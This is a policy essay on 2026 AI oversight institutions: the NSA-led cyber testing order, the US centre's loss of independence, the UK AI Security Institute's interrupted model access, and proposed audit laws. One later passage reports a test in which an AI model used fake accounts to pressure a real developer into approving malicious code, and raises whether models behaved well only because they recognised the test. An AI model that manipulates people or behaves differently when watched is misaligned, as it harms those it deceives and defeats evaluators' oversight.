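Trump had signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the cybersecurity agency that pays for the CVE catalogue) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The government would then ask the developer of such a model for access up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could also get early access.

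The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that this leaves the decision with an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, only requires the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director. Developers can refuse to give early access, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they cannot opt out of the NSA's measurements.

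The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate with industry on finding and fixing software flaws. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office were responsible for it. NIST runs the national database of such flaws but was not one of the responsible agencies.

People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The Bureau of Standards had a similar experience in 1953, when the armed forces took over its weapons divisions. In both cases, a security agency needed technical work from a civilian laboratory and ended up in charge of that work. Although the centre has lost some staff, its loss is smaller because it still has a part in the new testing framework.

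For AI companies, the NSA is an imperfect substitute. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers. OpenAI benefited from the two institutes' tests in 2025 because the testers told it what was wrong, often in detail, so it could fix the faults. A developer that receives only a classification, or nothing, learns much less. In the earlier model, *s* would therefore be well below *b* even if the NSA's tests were technically better. But the administration was choosing a tester for its own purposes, which did not require the developer to see the results.

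The agencies also differ in their ability to do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted whether CISA could do its part. The administration had cut the agency's staff by a third, pushed out nearly all its senior career officials and proposed to cut its budget by another $700 million.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was ready. It had met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the start date for testing, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). More than a month later, the framework was still secret, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

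The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for information about it, Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

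The test questions should be kept secret because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worried American officials most. These reasons apply less to the rules around the tests, such as who sees the results and how a company becomes a trusted partner.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. They already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.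 An extra assessor would take time and money, and the government has at most 30 days with a model, but Liu considers this manageable.

The research centres' own independence would be limited because they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still catch technical errors, but they would be in a difficult position if they concluded that their sponsor had misjudged a model for political reasons.

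### Closer to the White House

The centre changed its name from CAISI to its present one, CAISSI, in the autumn of 2026. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported the order behind the change, in which Trump told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name probably meant less than the change in 2025, when Lutnick changed the centre's mission as well as its name.

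The reporting lines matter more. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was necessary because of problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

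Supporters argue that this could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, because people in power can easily miss the findings of a small unit inside a measurement laboratory, whereas Kratsios and Cairncross can take a worrying result straight to the people who decide policy. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much such access can matter, since what the FAA's test pilots knew did not reach the colleagues who needed it.

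The argument about money is weaker, because Congress controls the budget. Obernolte and Babin already wanted to spend more before the move. Being close to one president may also make a body less attractive to the next, and the centre had only just survived its association with Biden.

Critics fear that the White House could politicise decisions on serious matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The informal arrangement increases the danger because, if no document sets out who may change a report, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has changed it.

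The White House also has an interest in favourable results. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply. The centre would be an obvious body to check. But a finding that a company had broken its promises would embarrass both the company and the president who had relied on them.

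None of this is proven capture by industry as Carpenter and Moss define it, because White House officials ordered the pause in publication and the companies are not known to have asked for it. The centre has still lost independence, because it depends on the executive branch.

### Industry, security and China

Companies' cooperation has made the centre more useful, because without the agreements it could test only products on sale and models that anyone can download. It has also made the centre harder to dismiss as a leftover from the Biden administration, since Lutnick could present it as a service to American business and five leading developers were using it.

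The timing of the government's decisions points more towards national security. Broad industry support in 2024 did not produce a law. The biggest change in the administration's attitude came in the spring of 2026, after Mythos showed what a model could do to computer networks. Companies had wanted much the same thing from the centre for two years, so their demand can't explain why the White House became interested when it did.

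Competition with China probably helped keep the centre open before Mythos. Its evaluations of DeepSeek gave the administration evidence that American models were better and safer, and Budd chose these evaluations as his main example of work worth publishing. The 2024 letters made a similar argument about other countries setting the rules. Companies and politicians may have found it easier to defend the centre as a way to stay ahead of foreign rivals than as a check on American developers.

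These explanations overlap, because officials worried about hackers or China still needed developers to hand over their models. If security had been the only consideration, the White House could have closed the centre and given all its work to the NSA. Instead it kept a civilian tester, which suggests that the companies' trust in the centre was a factor, though inertia and support in Congress could also explain it.

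In June 2026, however, industry and the security officials wanted different things for the centre, and the security officials prevailed. OpenAI had asked for a stronger centre in the Commerce Department. Within about a week, the president had put the NSA in charge of the most sensitive testing and his officials had told the centre to stop publishing. Neither the NSA nor a developer needs a public report to use a test result. Those who openly asked for publication, members of Congress and outside groups, had no service to withdraw if the White House refused.

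## The UK AI Security Institute

In June 2026 White House officials stopped the US centre from publishing its findings. Three months later they interrupted the UK institute's work by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access in October, apparently because British ministers argued for it. The developers said very little in public.

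### From Sunak to Burnham

Leaders of the companies whose models the institute now tests helped bring it about. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to The Star, Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. That November he announced the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park. His government promised to maintain its yearly funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

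The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory basis. It reports having £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. A minister could shrink it, merge it or change its purpose without new legislation, so it has as little legal protection as the US centre.

The institute has nevertheless survived changes of government, name and prime minister. Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The new government did not pass such a law, but it kept the institute.

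In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". The new word suited a government that wanted AI to bring economic growth, because it brought to mind threats from criminals and hostile states more than from developers. The institute's purpose changed less than the new name suggests. In a letter to Parliament that year, Kyle still warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misused them.

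Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). By November he had publicly thanked Sunak, from the rival party, for creating "a global asset" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

AI companies are not known to have campaigned for the institute's budget. Its most important customer was the government, especially after the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to the law firm Wiggin, the technology secretary and the security minister relied on the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models in an open letter to business leaders. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute (ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In June a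 minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to Mythos and Anthropic's Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Ministers who closed the institute would therefore have lost their main source of technical advice on a subject that increasingly worried them, along with some influence abroad. The institute was also close to the centre of power, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was Starmer's AI adviser. It cost little compared with other government spending on AI. The same minister told the Lords that the government was putting £1.6 billion into British AI companies and hardware, about 24 times the institute's yearly budget. The government's dependence on the institute's technical service, rather than industry's, probably protected it.

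### How the institute lost access

In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later it let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Until then, developers had chosen their own early users, including the UK institute.

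On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and the institute was not among them. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received the model. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Burnham about the decision, and Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security" (AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

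At that point it looked like Anthropic's own choice. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head, Sean Cairncross, had also been involved in stopping the US centre's reports. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

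The White House wanted American systems secured before developers shared a new model with partners. The senior official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Any such policy must have been recent, because the institute had tested Mythos and Fable before release only months earlier. The security argument also doesn't explain why the two countries could not test a model at the same time, as their institutes had done in 2024.

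Testing a model after American agencies can leave the institute with little or no time before release. Under Trump's June executive order, the US government may ask for a model up to 30 days before its wider release. If American agencies go first and use all 30 days, and the developer releases the model the next day, the institute has no time to test it before release. If they finish in 20 days, the institute has ten, about as long as SecureBio had for its biology tests of GPT-5.5.

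### What each developer did

Anthropic complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said that only a set of American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". This suggests the White House was already involved on 1 September, more than three weeks before Politico's story. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

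OpenAI's conduct is less clear. On 22 September, it launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from either company and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. But OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and it had let the institute study GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September.

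The loss was probably greatest for Mythos 5.1. The institute can test a model on general sale like any other customer, though too late for the developer to fix faults before release and without the special versions that refuse fewer requests. Mythos 5.1 never went on general sale, so the institute had no independent way to check how much better it was at cyberattacks than the version that had alarmed ministers in April.

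### How access came back

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. For Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days, counting from the launch.

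The Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). British ministers had an interest in taking the credit, and nobody has published an account of what Narayan offered or argued. Burnham had met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public, so the two governments were at least talking at the highest level.

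The White House may also have had its own reasons for changing its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the decision as part of a softer stance on international work on AI safety. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models. American agencies may also simply have finished their first reviews. In that case, the White House gave up less than the word "reversal" implies and could make the same request for the next important model.

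### Who depended on whom

The developers had good reason to want the institute's help, since it had found serious weaknesses in their safeguards. They may have privately asked the White House to relent, as Narayan did. But in public, neither company objected to the request, and Anthropic's remark about international partners was the closest either came to asking for the institute's access to be restored.

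The earlier model of a company's choice helps explain this if it includes the risk of defying the White House. Suppose the institute's tests are worth 10 to a developer, other testers could supply 4 of that, and being tested costs 3. The developer then gains 3 from the institute. Suppose also that handing over a model against the White House's wishes carries a one-in-twenty chance of another export ban, which would cost 1,000. The expected loss of 50 exceeds the gain of 3, so the developer withholds the model from the institute, even though it would be sorry to see the institute close.

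Anthropic had particular reason to be careful. The administration had already designated it a supply-chain risk, and in June had cut off its foreign customers. The institute depended on Anthropic for access, Anthropic depended on Washington for permission to sell, and the institute had nothing that Washington needed urgently. It helped that the institute was part of a close ally's government, which could raise the matter on its behalf, whereas a private tester in London would have had no minister to do so.

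Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Amodei was calling on governments to "pace the frontier" at the time. He could sincerely have wanted more oversight while his company complied with a request that reduced it. But for anyone relying on industry to protect an oversight body, how the company acts under pressure matters more than its chief executive's opinion.

### The argument over legal powers

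Giving the institute the power to demand a model would require legislation. In August 2026 ministers were still defending voluntary testing but had not ruled out legislation. One reasonable argument for voluntary testing is that a company acting under compulsion might hand over only the model. In 2025 OpenAI gave the institute much more than that, including prototypes of its safeguards.

The interruption weakened that case, because the developers' willingness to cooperate turned out to depend on a foreign government. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. She thought it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Even before the interruption, Ritchie had argued that Labour should keep its manifesto promise because the dangerous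 capabilities that seemed hypothetical in 2024 had arrived.

Ministers also began to sound less patient. On 12 October Narayan was due to warn in a speech that the leading developers could not be left to regulate themselves. He planned amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Butcher's summary suggests that these would tighten the rules requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches, but would not help the institute get access to an unreleased model.

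A law might not have helped much in September either. Parliament's obvious sanction would be to ban the sale in Britain of any model the institute had not tested. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had no British sales to lose. A ban would matter more for a product such as Opus 5.5, but a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might delay its British launch until Washington was satisfied. British customers would then wait longer, and the institute would still be the last to test the model.

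Legal powers would be more useful against a developer that refused access for its own reasons or gave the institute too little time. They would also make developers depend on the institute as manufacturers depend on the FAA, and give them the same motive to influence it. Britain could reduce that danger by requiring developers to give the institute access to their models without requiring its approval for release. A company then couldn't get an earlier release date by lobbying the institute.

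### The letter of 29 November

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to Burnham, and his office published it on GOV.UK the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Henry de Zoete had advised Sunak's government on AI, so his appointment under Labour is another sign that the institute is not tied to one party.

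The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this had sped up development. They were very uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. They thought, without much certainty, that if development continued as it was, AI might improve faster than people could learn to supervise it. Existing safety methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

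On the day he published the letter, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He also told them that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

He replied to the warning with four principles for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. People must be able to control AI at every level and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage those risks. Governments should try to get the most benefit from AI while limiting the harm. As he described them, none of these principles gave the institute a right to test a model before its release. He sent the committee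 a further letter that evening, and *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, repeated that humans must always keep control.

The letter is good evidence that the institute can tell ministers things developers might not like. Only seven weeks after regaining access to the companies' models, its directors told the prime minister that the companies' safety methods might not be adequate. The letter is weaker evidence that the institute is independent of ministers. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda, so the warning helped him, and his office published it. A letter criticising one of his policies would have been stronger evidence.

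Burnham said some people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had also told him that governments needed to intervene. But Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who had asked about AI, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. A company may support independent checks and still want to control what the public learns from them.

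### Finding more users in Britain

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. They point out that other public bodies and American nonprofits are beginning to compete with it. They also want it to support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and check AI systems for others. These firms already provide 12,500 jobs and add more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government has estimated that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That would require enormous growth in a few years, so it is better to treat the figure as an ambition than a forecast.

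The institute could maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard, so that a tester trained at one firm could start work quickly at another. It could also advise the government on what to require when it buys AI tests, especially for critical infrastructure, where officials may want a British supplier. The UK Accreditation Service, which already checks the competence of laboratories and inspectors, could then certify firms that met the requirements.

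A hospital trust choosing an AI system, for example, might have to commission a test from a certified firm. The firm would run the test in Inspect, and the trust would compare the results with a requirement the institute had helped to write. The White House could not interrupt this process by asking Anthropic to withhold its next model. The institute would also gain support from test firms, public buyers and developers who wanted public contracts. This would be closer to the varied support Carpenter thinks an independent agency needs.

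But the same firms might become substitutes for the institute. If it trains ten good British testing firms, a future minister can more easily argue that the country no longer needs a public tester. Each firm would also prefer requirements that suited its own methods, and an institute that wanted the industry to grow might hesitate to set a standard that most firms failed. Leaving certification to the accreditation service would help, because the body that encouraged the firms would not also decide which were good enough.

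Staff time is the more immediate problem. If the institute has 100 technical staff and assigns 15 to supporting Inspect and 10 to procurement, it loses a quarter of the people who could be testing models, just as good tests are becoming longer and more expensive. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset and warn against turning the institute into a research funder (it already awards some grants) or putting it in charge of introducing AI across the public sector. They also acknowledge that supporting an industry goes beyond its present remit and would need a deliberate political decision.

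### Staff, agreements and company money

The institute needs people who understand how developers build models, and many of those people have worked for developers. Leung came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, until recently the institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience helps testers know where to look, but someone who hopes to return to a developer has a reason not to antagonise it. The institute also pays less than private companies do, so staff always have a financial reason to leave.

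Irving's behaviour suggests that a tester with a background in industry can still be willing to criticise it. In October he told the Guardian that AI companies' security was too weak to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. But he had left the institute by then, and may have been freer to speak than a serving official.

Sunak later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Nothing suggests that he made any decision in office expecting the job, and by then he had no control over the institute. But developers sometimes hire former politicians, and the prospect of such a job could influence a future minister. This is a reason to publish the terms of these appointments and limit lobbying afterwards.

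The government's wider agreements with developers create a more lasting conflict of interest. In February 2025, the month it renamed the institute, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. It made a similar agreement with OpenAI that July. Both companies are therefore possible suppliers and investors, and the institute also tests their models. The institute sits inside the technology secretary's department, and a secretary who is trying to persuade a company to open offices in London may not welcome a damaging report about its latest model.

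So far the institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings. In October 2026 Anthropic faced embarrassing publicity about a test in which its Mythos 5 model used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If the models recognised the test, their good behaviour is much weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere. The incident also reflected badly on the institute, whose test had affected an outsider. But the institute disputed Anthropic's explanation, which a tester afraid of losing the company's cooperation might not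 have done.

Plans for a biosecurity laboratory, announced in October 2026, include contributions from companies. The laboratory could test whether a model's advice on biology would work in practice, which written tests can't fully establish, and developers would benefit from the results. Taxpayer funding has so far been the institute's strongest protection against pressure from developers. Company money for one laboratory would not remove that protection, but it would matter whether a contributor could withdraw after a bad result. Fixed payments over several years that give companies no say in what the laboratory tests or publishes would be safer than contributions they could reconsider each year.

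## Compulsory audits, private auditors and who pays for them

The UK institute lost early access to new models in September 2026 because no law required developers to provide it. An obvious remedy is to make independent checks compulsory. Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly audits of large AI developers, and members of Congress and Anthropic have drafted federal versions. Most of these measures assign the audits to private firms, so they could make checks on AI more secure without doing much to protect a public institute.

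In the earlier model, a legal requirement greatly increases *b*, the value of a test to the developer. But an institute benefits only if nobody else may do the work. If any competent firm can sign the report, *s*, the value of a substitute, is almost as large as *b*, and developers would lose little without the institute. A compulsory test also gives a developer more reason to influence whoever carries it out, since the developer can no longer refuse the test.

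### The Illinois law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois added an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later.

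The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people. The auditor checks whether the company has met the law's requirements and followed its plan. If the plan promises a test for biological misuse before every release, the auditor can ask for the results. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the test was adequate, so a developer that follows a weak plan could pass.

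The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict this to its own premises and forbid note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, after removing trade secrets and sensitive security information, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials have no clear right to see more than the public does.

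No one in Illinois gains the power to block a model's release because it is dangerous. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The larger penalty is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue, although a bad audit could also worry customers and investors.

A public AI institute has no formal role in the Illinois audits. However, developers must explain how their plans use national and international standards, so the US centre could influence the audits by writing good standards. Its work would then be useful to Illinois, but neither the state nor the auditors would have any say over its budget.

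AI companies helped shape the law. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that late amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company secrets. Clearer qualifications could well improve the audits, so their influence is not in itself a sign of capture.

### The FRONTIER Act

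The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for an annual audit and a separate system of government-licensed private verifiers. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The audit resembles the one in Illinois. It would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would choose and pay an auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. The main improvement is that a new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would write minimum requirements for those plans and receive unredacted copies of the reports.

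Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is much harder to judge than whether a company did what it promised, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

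To get a licence, a firm would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. Once hired, it could examine the developer's records and systems and interview its staff. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the firm would then have seven days to say whether the response was good enough. The public would get a redacted version of the report.

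A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, development or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and appeal to the courts.

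The under secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, including suits over ordinary negligence. Few firms might otherwise accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection leaves the threat of losing the licence as their main incentive to be careful.

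The bill bars developers from tying an auditor's fee to the result, but its section on verifiers has no such rule. Developers would presumably pay the verifiers, since the bill requires them to "retain" one. The under secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and could include a similar ban. Congress's audit office would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

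The bill gives the US centre less than the sponsors' June draft did. Under that draft, the centre would have licensed the auditors and, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, received $100 million a year. In the July version, the new under secretary licenses the auditors, and the sponsors' summary gives the centre no role. The Commerce Department would probably still need the centre's staff to check a verifier's methods or assess a dangerous model. But it could also hire others, so compulsory verification would not guarantee the centre's survival.

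### OpenAI's support for binding rules

In June, Sam Altman urged Congress to reject any requirement for government approval before a model's release. On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including common methods for independent assessment, incident reporting and pre-deployment evaluations of a model's alignment. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also reports that the company backed four California bills, two of which the governor had just signed.

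Six days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The June and September positions conflict less than they seem to, because a compulsory evaluation before release need not amount to government approval if the developer or a firm it has hired decides whether the model passes. OpenAI also had practical reasons to want a federal law. The FRONTIER Act would override the overlapping parts of state laws, including SB 315, and Rep. Obernolte's office presented it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

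The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers from sudden decisions by the executive branch, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, called these controls a de facto licensing regime and argued that they made a federal law urgent. Under the bill, a federal official could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by issuing an emergency order, and would have to justify each order. A developer could therefore support the bill mainly because it limits the government.

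OpenAI didn't support every kind of oversight equally. In September it favoured a separate negotiation in the Senate Commerce Committee more than any other company did. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical of those talks because they might let the industry police itself.

### Anthropic's draft

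Anthropic had publicly taken a tougher position. In June it called for "more serious and binding regulation" and wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict, according to Quartz (2026). But on 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, and many safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

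The draft also required outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. They would need no licence, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

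The Commerce Department would need a federal court order to stop a dangerous model. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator and would have to consider the harm the order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim did find the draft better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

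Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. This was a reasonable worry after the administration's treatment of Anthropic that year. He said that courts could act quickly in an emergency and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. He also promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that some AI accidents may be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and argue later. He added that the government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be the evaluator, whom the developer would choose.

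The row was awkward for Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it would rewrite the draft.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
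| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer, with no licence needed |
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Who sees the findings | Public and state officials, with redactions | Commerce in full, public with redactions | Commerce in full, public with redactions | Commerce, at least |
| Who can stop a release on safety grounds | Nobody | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | A federal court, if Commerce asks |
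| Role for a public institute | Can write standards | Can advise Commerce | Can advise Commerce on methods and licences | Can help Commerce make its case |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Not enacted | Not enacted | Draft that Anthropic promised to revise |

### Who should set the standards

On 16 September, the day after Lehane's announcement, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and groups that specialise in AI risk. In the letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they called for mandatory, independent audits. They also asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, and not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

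The main weakness of a compliance audit is that it holds developers only to promises they chose to make. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this, since the under secretary would set minimum requirements. But each verifier would propose its own tests, and the government would need enough expertise to reject bad ones. The bill would also override several state laws, which conflicts with the letter's position on them.

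A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government do the testing itself. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to a new Energy Department programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) because it would build up the government's own knowledge. Of these proposals, the bill comes closest to making a public tester indispensable. But that tester would be in the Energy Department, so the US centre might lose more work than it gained. The programme would also need far more staff than the centre has.

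Congress had passed none of these bills by early December, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. On 1 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was again asking Congress to regulate the whole industry. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

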